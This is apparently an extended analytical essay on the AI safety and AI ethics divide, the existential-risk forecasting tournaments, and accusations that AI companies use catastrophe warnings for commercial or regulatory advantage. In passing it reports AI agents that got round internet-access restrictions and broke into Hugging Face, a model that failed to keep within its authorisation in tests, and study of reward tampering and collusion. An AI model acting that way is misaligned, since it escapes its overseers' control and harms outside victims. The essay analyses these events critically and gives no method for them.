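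The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, calculated here as the share of collaborations that link two authors from the same field. It was 83.1% overall. The figures for each group were lower, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, because a collaboration across the divide counts against both groups but only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have been within the same field.

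The difference is real, but 83.1% probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, yet by their own count 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists. The percentages don't include a separate category for these authors. The authors' labels also come from the same papers as the links between them. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts as a link and makes both more likely to be labelled "safety", so some homophily would appear even if nobody cared about the divide.

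Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety author to an ethics author. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%. They concluded that exchange between the two fields is fragile and depends on a few people.

But when the labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, whatever the subject. The study's better evidence of a gap is that chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

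### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted research by its source. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. They looked for overlap by checking how often a paper from one field fitted a category drawn up for the other.

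AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their results, that benchmarks mislead, that governments lack suitable rules, and that people will use AI maliciously. But they often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone to account after a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent the failure.

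Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study software that manages workers, the environmental costs of AI and people's ability to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study systems that tamper with their own rewards, collude with each other or improve themselves. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their work, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Few of these differences in what people choose to study are contradictions.

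The wording of safety abstracts has moved closer to that of ethics abstracts over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took this as a possible sign of convergence but noted that researchers may simply be using the same AI tools to write.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the tension: attacking the other side, refusing to engage with it, attending the same conferences but talking past each other, and "critical bridging". In the last of these, people state where they disagree and look for specific problems to work on together, such as designing tests that cover both kinds of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding, lobbying and moral philosophy out of their analysis. They concede that money and politics may be the main causes of open hostility, and that confrontation may sometimes be better than a compromise that weakens regulation. A conflict theorist would say that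 they propose a remedy without analysing the most likely cause.

The separation between the two sides fits either theory. A mistake theorist can say that people who never work together don't learn what the other side knows, while a conflict theorist can say that groups competing for money and influence have no reason to work together. In many cases there may be no quarrel to explain, because people in different specialties, such as dentists and heart surgeons, seldom write papers together. Researchers would have to follow people over time to see whether those who start collaborating change their views, or whether they collaborate only while they are funded to do so.

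### A tournament that was supposed to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, directly tested whether argument brings people's views closer together. The participants disagreed about how likely catastrophe is, so the results bear more on the dispute between people who predict doom and people who dismiss it than on the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.

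The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money by writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

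Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that experts and superforecasters were supposed to combine knowledge with forecasting skill and converge on good predictions, but they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups differed most over AI, and few people changed their minds.

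The conditions were far from ideal. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, reading notes others had written in a hurry, and arguing in comment threads with pseudonymous strangers. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

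People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. This suggests that people differ more generally in how dangerous they think the world is, since an argument about AI alone would not explain the pattern.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, proposed that participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This explanation is a mistake theory, but a less hopeful one than usual, because the error it describes lasted through four months of discussion.

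### Eight weeks with the other side

Alexander thought the participants might have needed more time, because many had never encountered the arguments about AI and had a dozen other subjects to discuss. The institute had already run a second project, dealing only with AI, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The worried participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried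 participant spent 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

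Some of the small change in estimates was due to events rather than argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

This definition of catastrophe is much narrower than the usual one, since it excludes a future where machines rule a large and prosperous human population. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. But the gap remained when the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median worried participant put the probability at 32%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

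Despite these differences, the groups made some similar long-term forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They disagreed about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

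Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter asked whether the worried group trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, whether or not they usually favour theoretical arguments.

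Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group and the sceptics could each state the other's case well, which they should have had trouble doing if they had simply misunderstood each other. However, a commenter noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own view with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of that view left this out.

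### Why future events may not settle it either

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

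That seems very little for such an important discovery, but simple arithmetic limits how much agreement two people can expect from any future event. In this invented example, both people think there is a 20% chance that the evaluators will find the abilities:

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 45% | 3.4% | 41.6 points |
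| If they do not | 20% | 0.4% | 19.6 points |

The average gap afterwards is 0.2 × 41.6 + 0.8 × 19.6, which is 24 points, the same as today. With other numbers, the average gap would also stay the same, as long as both people are consistent, give the event the same probability, and the same person has the higher estimate whether or not the event happens. They can expect an event to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so it isn't surprising that good cruxes were hard to find.

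The two groups also cared most about different questions. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems that actually sought power. An experiment that reassured one group could therefore leave the other's view unchanged.

### How the forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%,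 and the experts 24.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. Those with the most accurate short-term forecasts were as worried about extinction as the rest.

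Neither side can therefore use these results to show that it is right about the end of the century. But they should affect how people use the old estimates, since the superforecasters' 1% is an opinion from October 2022, held by people who expected much slower progress than AI has made since. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

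### Agreement about what to do

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to automate AI research and then advances extremely fast. *AI as Normal Technology* came out the same month. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece by the same two authors, has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

In November 2025, people from both teams nevertheless wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They kept their opposed forecasts but agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that it might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade, and that nobody has solved alignment. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself without oversight, that developers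 should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what companies are doing.

The article is weak evidence that argument changes minds, since its writers listed beliefs they had in common and did not claim to have converted each other. It does show that people can support the same programme while disagreeing about the forecast. Several sceptics in the 2023 project seemed to take a similar view. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

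### What a better experiment would look like

The simplest mistake theory predicts that informed people who argue in good faith will converge, and in these two projects they mostly did not. That doesn't establish conflict theory, because people disagreed for months with little obvious conflict of interest between them. Nobody in the tournament gained or lost power based on whose estimate prevailed, and the organisers paid people to be persuasive and accurate.

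The participants' interests may still have influenced them. A commenter on the 2023 results argued that people who work on AI safety have a lot to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would lose less by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Neither project isolated this influence, because the groups differed in profession, social circle and hours worked as well as in opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues also selected people for their scepticism, so the sceptics' failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence against the arguments than it would be from people chosen at random.

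Different background assumptions could produce the same result without any bias. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's conclusions, and know that everyone knows them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is the weak part of this result when it is applied to real disputes. A sceptic who starts from how slowly history has moved and a worried expert who starts from mammal extinctions do not meet that requirement.

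Beliefs about frightening subjects sometimes respond to argument. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that people became durably less convinced of a conspiracy theory after a chatbot gave them evidence tailored to their own reasons for believing it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also made survey respondents more worried about AI. But evidence about a past event already exists, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Experts with settled views may also be harder to persuade than the public, though slow changes of mind are not unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on a joint project with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

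An experiment that separated these explanations would have to vary one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Whether participants have careers or money at stake | People with nothing at stake converge, and the others do not |
| Background assumptions | The subject, using arguments of the same form about AI and about unrelated matters | The same people resist long theoretical arguments on every subject |
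| Too little time | The length of the discussion, assigned at random | Pairs who have a year converge more than pairs who have a month |
| Lack of evidence | How soon the questions have known answers | People agree once the answers arrive, but not before |

Every participant should also say which policies they would support if the risk were 1%, 5% or 25%. If two people chose different policies at the same risk, as Anna and Carla did in the earlier example, better forecasts would not end their dispute.

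The study in the first row is the hardest to carry out because researchers can't randomly assign people to careers. They could instead record people's estimates before and after a move into or out of an AI company or safety organisation, although someone may change jobs because their views have already changed.

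## Conflict readings of AI companies and their critics

When an AI company warns of catastrophe, people often ask what it gains from the warning, and critics have offered three answers. The warning may be advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. It may lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow but a smaller rival can't. Or it may draw politicians' attention away from the harm AI already does.

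A company could be guilty of any one of these without being guilty of the others. They are also hard to combine, because a company that wants rules to keep out its rivals needs legislators to act, while one that is trying to distract legislators would prefer them to do nothing.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known accusation about rivals in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed a story economists tell about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money as part of a "cartel of government-blessed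 AI vendors".

He thought the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and by his account the same banks then grew much larger.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Even if the Baptists are right about the danger, the law they get may mainly protect the bootleggers. That is a reason to write the law carefully, for instance by exempting small companies, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen also stretched the term "bootlegger" by saying it probably applies to anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic." A grant may bias a university researcher who warns about AI, but she has no product to protect from competition.

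In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its regulators. Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

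*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, in The Decoder, reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also rejected the charge.

On a podcast that May, Sacks had acknowledged that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reprinted the remarks as proof of his foresight. But in them he was claiming that the alarm was exaggerated, which could be true even if Anthropic had no strategy.

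### The tobacco comparison

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, wants stricter regulation of AI companies, the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks want. But its head of journalism agrees with them that the companies' warnings are a strategy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives respond to evidence of present harm by talking about future catastrophe instead.

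His main evidence is the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Elon Musk and some other executives signed it, and none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the industry's profits. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' language about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules those companies had designed in the United States.

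Musk's conduct looks bad, since he founded his own AI company the same year he signed the letter. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and a pause would have hurt OpenAI most because it had the leading model. If Musk had a hidden motive, a wish to slow a rival explains his signature better than a wish to hide present harms. Von der Leyen's speech shows she had heard the warnings, but not that she would have regulated more strictly without them. The broader evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is also weak.

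Kayser-Bril also claims that official documents from before 2023, such as one from the US government in 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. The White House's 2016 report on the future of AI did mention the possibility of machines driving humans extinct, though it concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. He is therefore right that governments' priorities changed, but the idea was not new to them.

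He points out that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, has always played it down. This counts against his explanation as much as for it, because if every other industry thought that admitting to a catastrophic risk would hurt it, he needs to explain why AI companies would expect to benefit.

### Whether fear sells

People who take the danger seriously find it strange to accuse AI companies of talking about extinction for profit. If the public came to believe that AI would probably kill everyone, governments would be under great pressure to shut down the industry. Governments would sacrifice much more to prevent extinction than to prevent biased software or translators losing their jobs, so an executive who cared only about profit should prefer to talk about bias.

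Critics can answer that hardly anyone takes the warning literally. Listeners who find extinction too outlandish to consider may conclude only that the company thinks its product is very powerful, so the executive could impress investors with little risk of being shut down. Executives also tend to offer a softer message than "AI will kill everyone". Amodei (2026) writes of AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". A reader who accepts that has no reason to close a careful company, though they will want to regulate careless ones.

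The two sides disagree about whether frightening warnings benefit an AI company. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company is worth 100, and a warning raises its value to 110 by convincing investors that its product is powerful. If closure would make the company worthless, the warning raises its expected value as long as it adds less than about nine percentage points to the chance of closure, since 91% of 110 is about 100. The accusation of hype is plausible if the public ignores the warning, but much less so if people believe it and act on it.

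By late 2026 there was evidence for both. In an NBC exit poll that November, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The same month, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so investors evidently did not expect governments to close it. The valuation comes from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which calls for deep cynicism about the company's motives.

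In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, accused AI labs of hype. He said they were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him alongside other industry leaders.

Market reactions gave some support to the idea that a warning can also serve as an advertisement. On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing AI down, and Anthropic's shares rose 5%. He mentioned in passing that the company was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. One day's trading is weak evidence, and it doesn't show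 what Amodei intended.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

A company that only pretended to fear its own systems would be reluctant to lose time or sales over them, but OpenAI lost both. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it stopped more training after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

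These decisions are hard to explain as publicity, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, since a company selling an agent that breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. But the commercial pressure is weaker than it looks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, not OpenAI's customers, and that customers have little reason to leave over harm done to someone else. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took its systems' misbehaviour seriously, though they don't show that its executives expect human extinction.

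Anthropic's record is more mixed. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge doesn't constrain a company until the company has to keep it, so dropping it as competition grew fits self-interest well, but it also fits a sincere belief that a careful company does no good by falling behind.

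Then, in November, Anthropic did slow down without the pledge, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. According to Mynavi News, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The delay put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Anthropic had released two new models earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reported, and it announced the delay only after it had sold its shares.

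Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that it can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it is ahead of them, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. On this theory, commercial success serves the mission, so nearly anything profitable that Anthropic does can count as safety work. The theory could be correct, but it means that only the company's sacrifices can help outsiders judge its motives.

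### The laws that companies ask for

Anthropic's support for particular laws is a better test of the accusation about rivals. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it does little to harm start-ups, despite Sacks's accusation. But it also required little change from Anthropic, which already published plans of this kind. Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei's proposals in general on these grounds, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he wants the government to require the tests that Anthropic already carries out.

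The proposals of November 2026 would burden Anthropic more. According to Mynavi News, they would let the authorities block a company from training a model or using it internally. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. A company that obeyed every rule could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Companies that lobby for regulation to protect themselves usually want a single national rule instead, with immunity for those who follow it.

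The rules would still suit the leading companies in one way, because they would cover only developers at or near the frontier of AI, so a challenger would become subject to them just as it began to catch up. Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve its successor, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying a wait of only 14 days. A critic will say that he demands more of others than of himself, but anyone in a race has reason to accept a restriction that binds everybody and refuse to bear it alone, as the earlier example of two companies considering a joint pause showed.

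### How people received the calls to slow down

In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies had asked for something similar. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many signatories presumably had pay or shares that depended on their employers' growth, which makes a simple financial motive less likely. But they asked only for tools, so signing required little sacrifice.

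The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised the letter without relying much on motives. It treated Anthropic as a signatory, although the signatories were individuals, and called the company's position incoherent. It argued that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, but Anthropic wanted to deny China advanced chips and accused Chinese firms of copying its models. This is a mistake theorist's objection, which Anthropic could answer by explaining how the two policies are compatible.

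Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within two days. The New Indian Express observes that none of them named a rate of progress they would accept, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it. It also reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own SpaceXAI had telephoned the president in August and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs.

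Others questioned the companies' motives. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their reasons were purely altruistic, since nothing prevented them from slowing down by themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* revived the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument, and added that if all the leading companies slowed down together, they could cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

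The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raised nearly the opposite suspicion to Sacks's, that Amodei hoped to pre-empt government regulation by offering industry standards instead. Both suspicions could be right if the companies wrote weak rules that still kept out newcomers. But one critic explained the essay as a plot to bring in regulation and the other as a plot to avoid it, so the explanations depend heavily on what each critic already believed. The second part of the essay, which calls for powers to stop companies' training, has made The Tribune's reading harder to defend.

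Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made the more concrete complaint that Anthropic had committed only to admitting evaluators, which lets others watch what it does but does not slow it down. That was accurate in September, but the delay announced in November partly addresses it.

Karpf thought that Amodei sincerely believed what he wrote but was "not worried enough to delay going public". His best criticism, about who pays the evaluators, would apply however good Amodei's motives were. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from its investors. Bank examiners, the precedent Amodei cites, work for the government. The American Conservative raised a related concern about METR, the evaluator Amodei named as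 an example, because some of its funding came from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

Thinking about interests is useful here because it leads to a practical change. Evaluators whom a public body paid and the company couldn't dismiss would be more trustworthy, whatever Amodei's motives are.

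The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which also counts against the claim of regulatory capture. As The New Indian Express remarks, "One does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing you." A company could still be in conflict with one part of the government while gaining influence over another, and after the November elections Congress was the part worth influencing, since Democrats who favour regulation take control there in January 2027.

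### Money against regulation, and for it

Those who accuse AI companies of self-interest usually have interests too. Huang sells the chips that companies need to build larger models, and Gomez competes with the companies he called a cartel. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI laws. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. The network's non-profit arm can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors.

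According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. It spent $8 million of that on defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes a critic who said the network wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding the subject. The network's strategists said their aim was national leadership in AI, with policies that protect workers and families.

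The other side also had more company money. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund, spent over $63 million on candidates who wanted stricter rules, including $15 million supporting Bores. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats, so the totals are weak evidence of which message voters preferred.

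The industry does not have a single interest in this contest. One AI company helped pay for the campaign for regulation, while another's president helped pay for the campaign against it. Even OpenAI's executives did not act together, since Altman endorsed a slower pace in the same month that Brockman, according to the *New York Times*, withdrew from a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future. A conflict theorist who refers to "the AI companies" therefore has to specify which company, and sometimes which executive, is meant.

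### Campaigners who see companies as opponents

Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $2 million in the 2026 elections against two candidates, both of whom lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. If it applied that policy literally, it would have to oppose politicians whom Anthropic's money had helped elect, even if they voted for every safety law it wanted.

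Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Infobae noted that his diagnosis was almost the same as Amodei's, but that they disagreed over whether a company that accepts it should keep building AI. Infobae considered this the most important difference. A conflict theorist would say they disagreed because Amodei still had a company to run. Amodei's stated reason is that if careful developers stop, authoritarian states will build AI first. Someone could test that factual claim by looking at how quickly Chinese developers are catching up.

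Critics have looked for Coxon's motives too. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) said that alarm about AI had become a route to celebrity and political influence. It may have, but NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company vested, so seeking fame this way would have cost him money. Safety campaigners can also have salaries, donors and reputations that depend on the danger being real, and they should expect others to question their motives as they question the companies'.

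### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive matters most when the audience has to take their word. In September Amodei predicted that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet. Part of his authority comes from what he has seen inside Anthropic, which outsiders cannot check. So they have good reason to give his forecast less weight than the same forecast from someone with no commercial interest in AI.

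If Amodei would have made the prediction whether or not it was true, his making it is no evidence either way. A listener who decides this should return to what she believed before he spoke, not adopt the opposite view, and should still consider evidence from other people, such as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

A person's track record can be a better guide to their reliability than their motives, as long as the critic reports it fairly. The Blaze notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 over concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. It then says that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". None of the concerns it lists was about destroying civilization, so the comparison shows little about how well Amodei predicts.

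An argument doesn't depend on trust if anyone can check its premises. The Blaze concedes that a researcher's career and political connections cannot settle what the policy should be. Andreessen also said in 2023 that impugning people's motives is not enough, then argued that AI can't decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and so has no goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not alive either, yet they pursued an aim that nobody had given them. That is a good reason to doubt his argument, regardless of his investments in AI.
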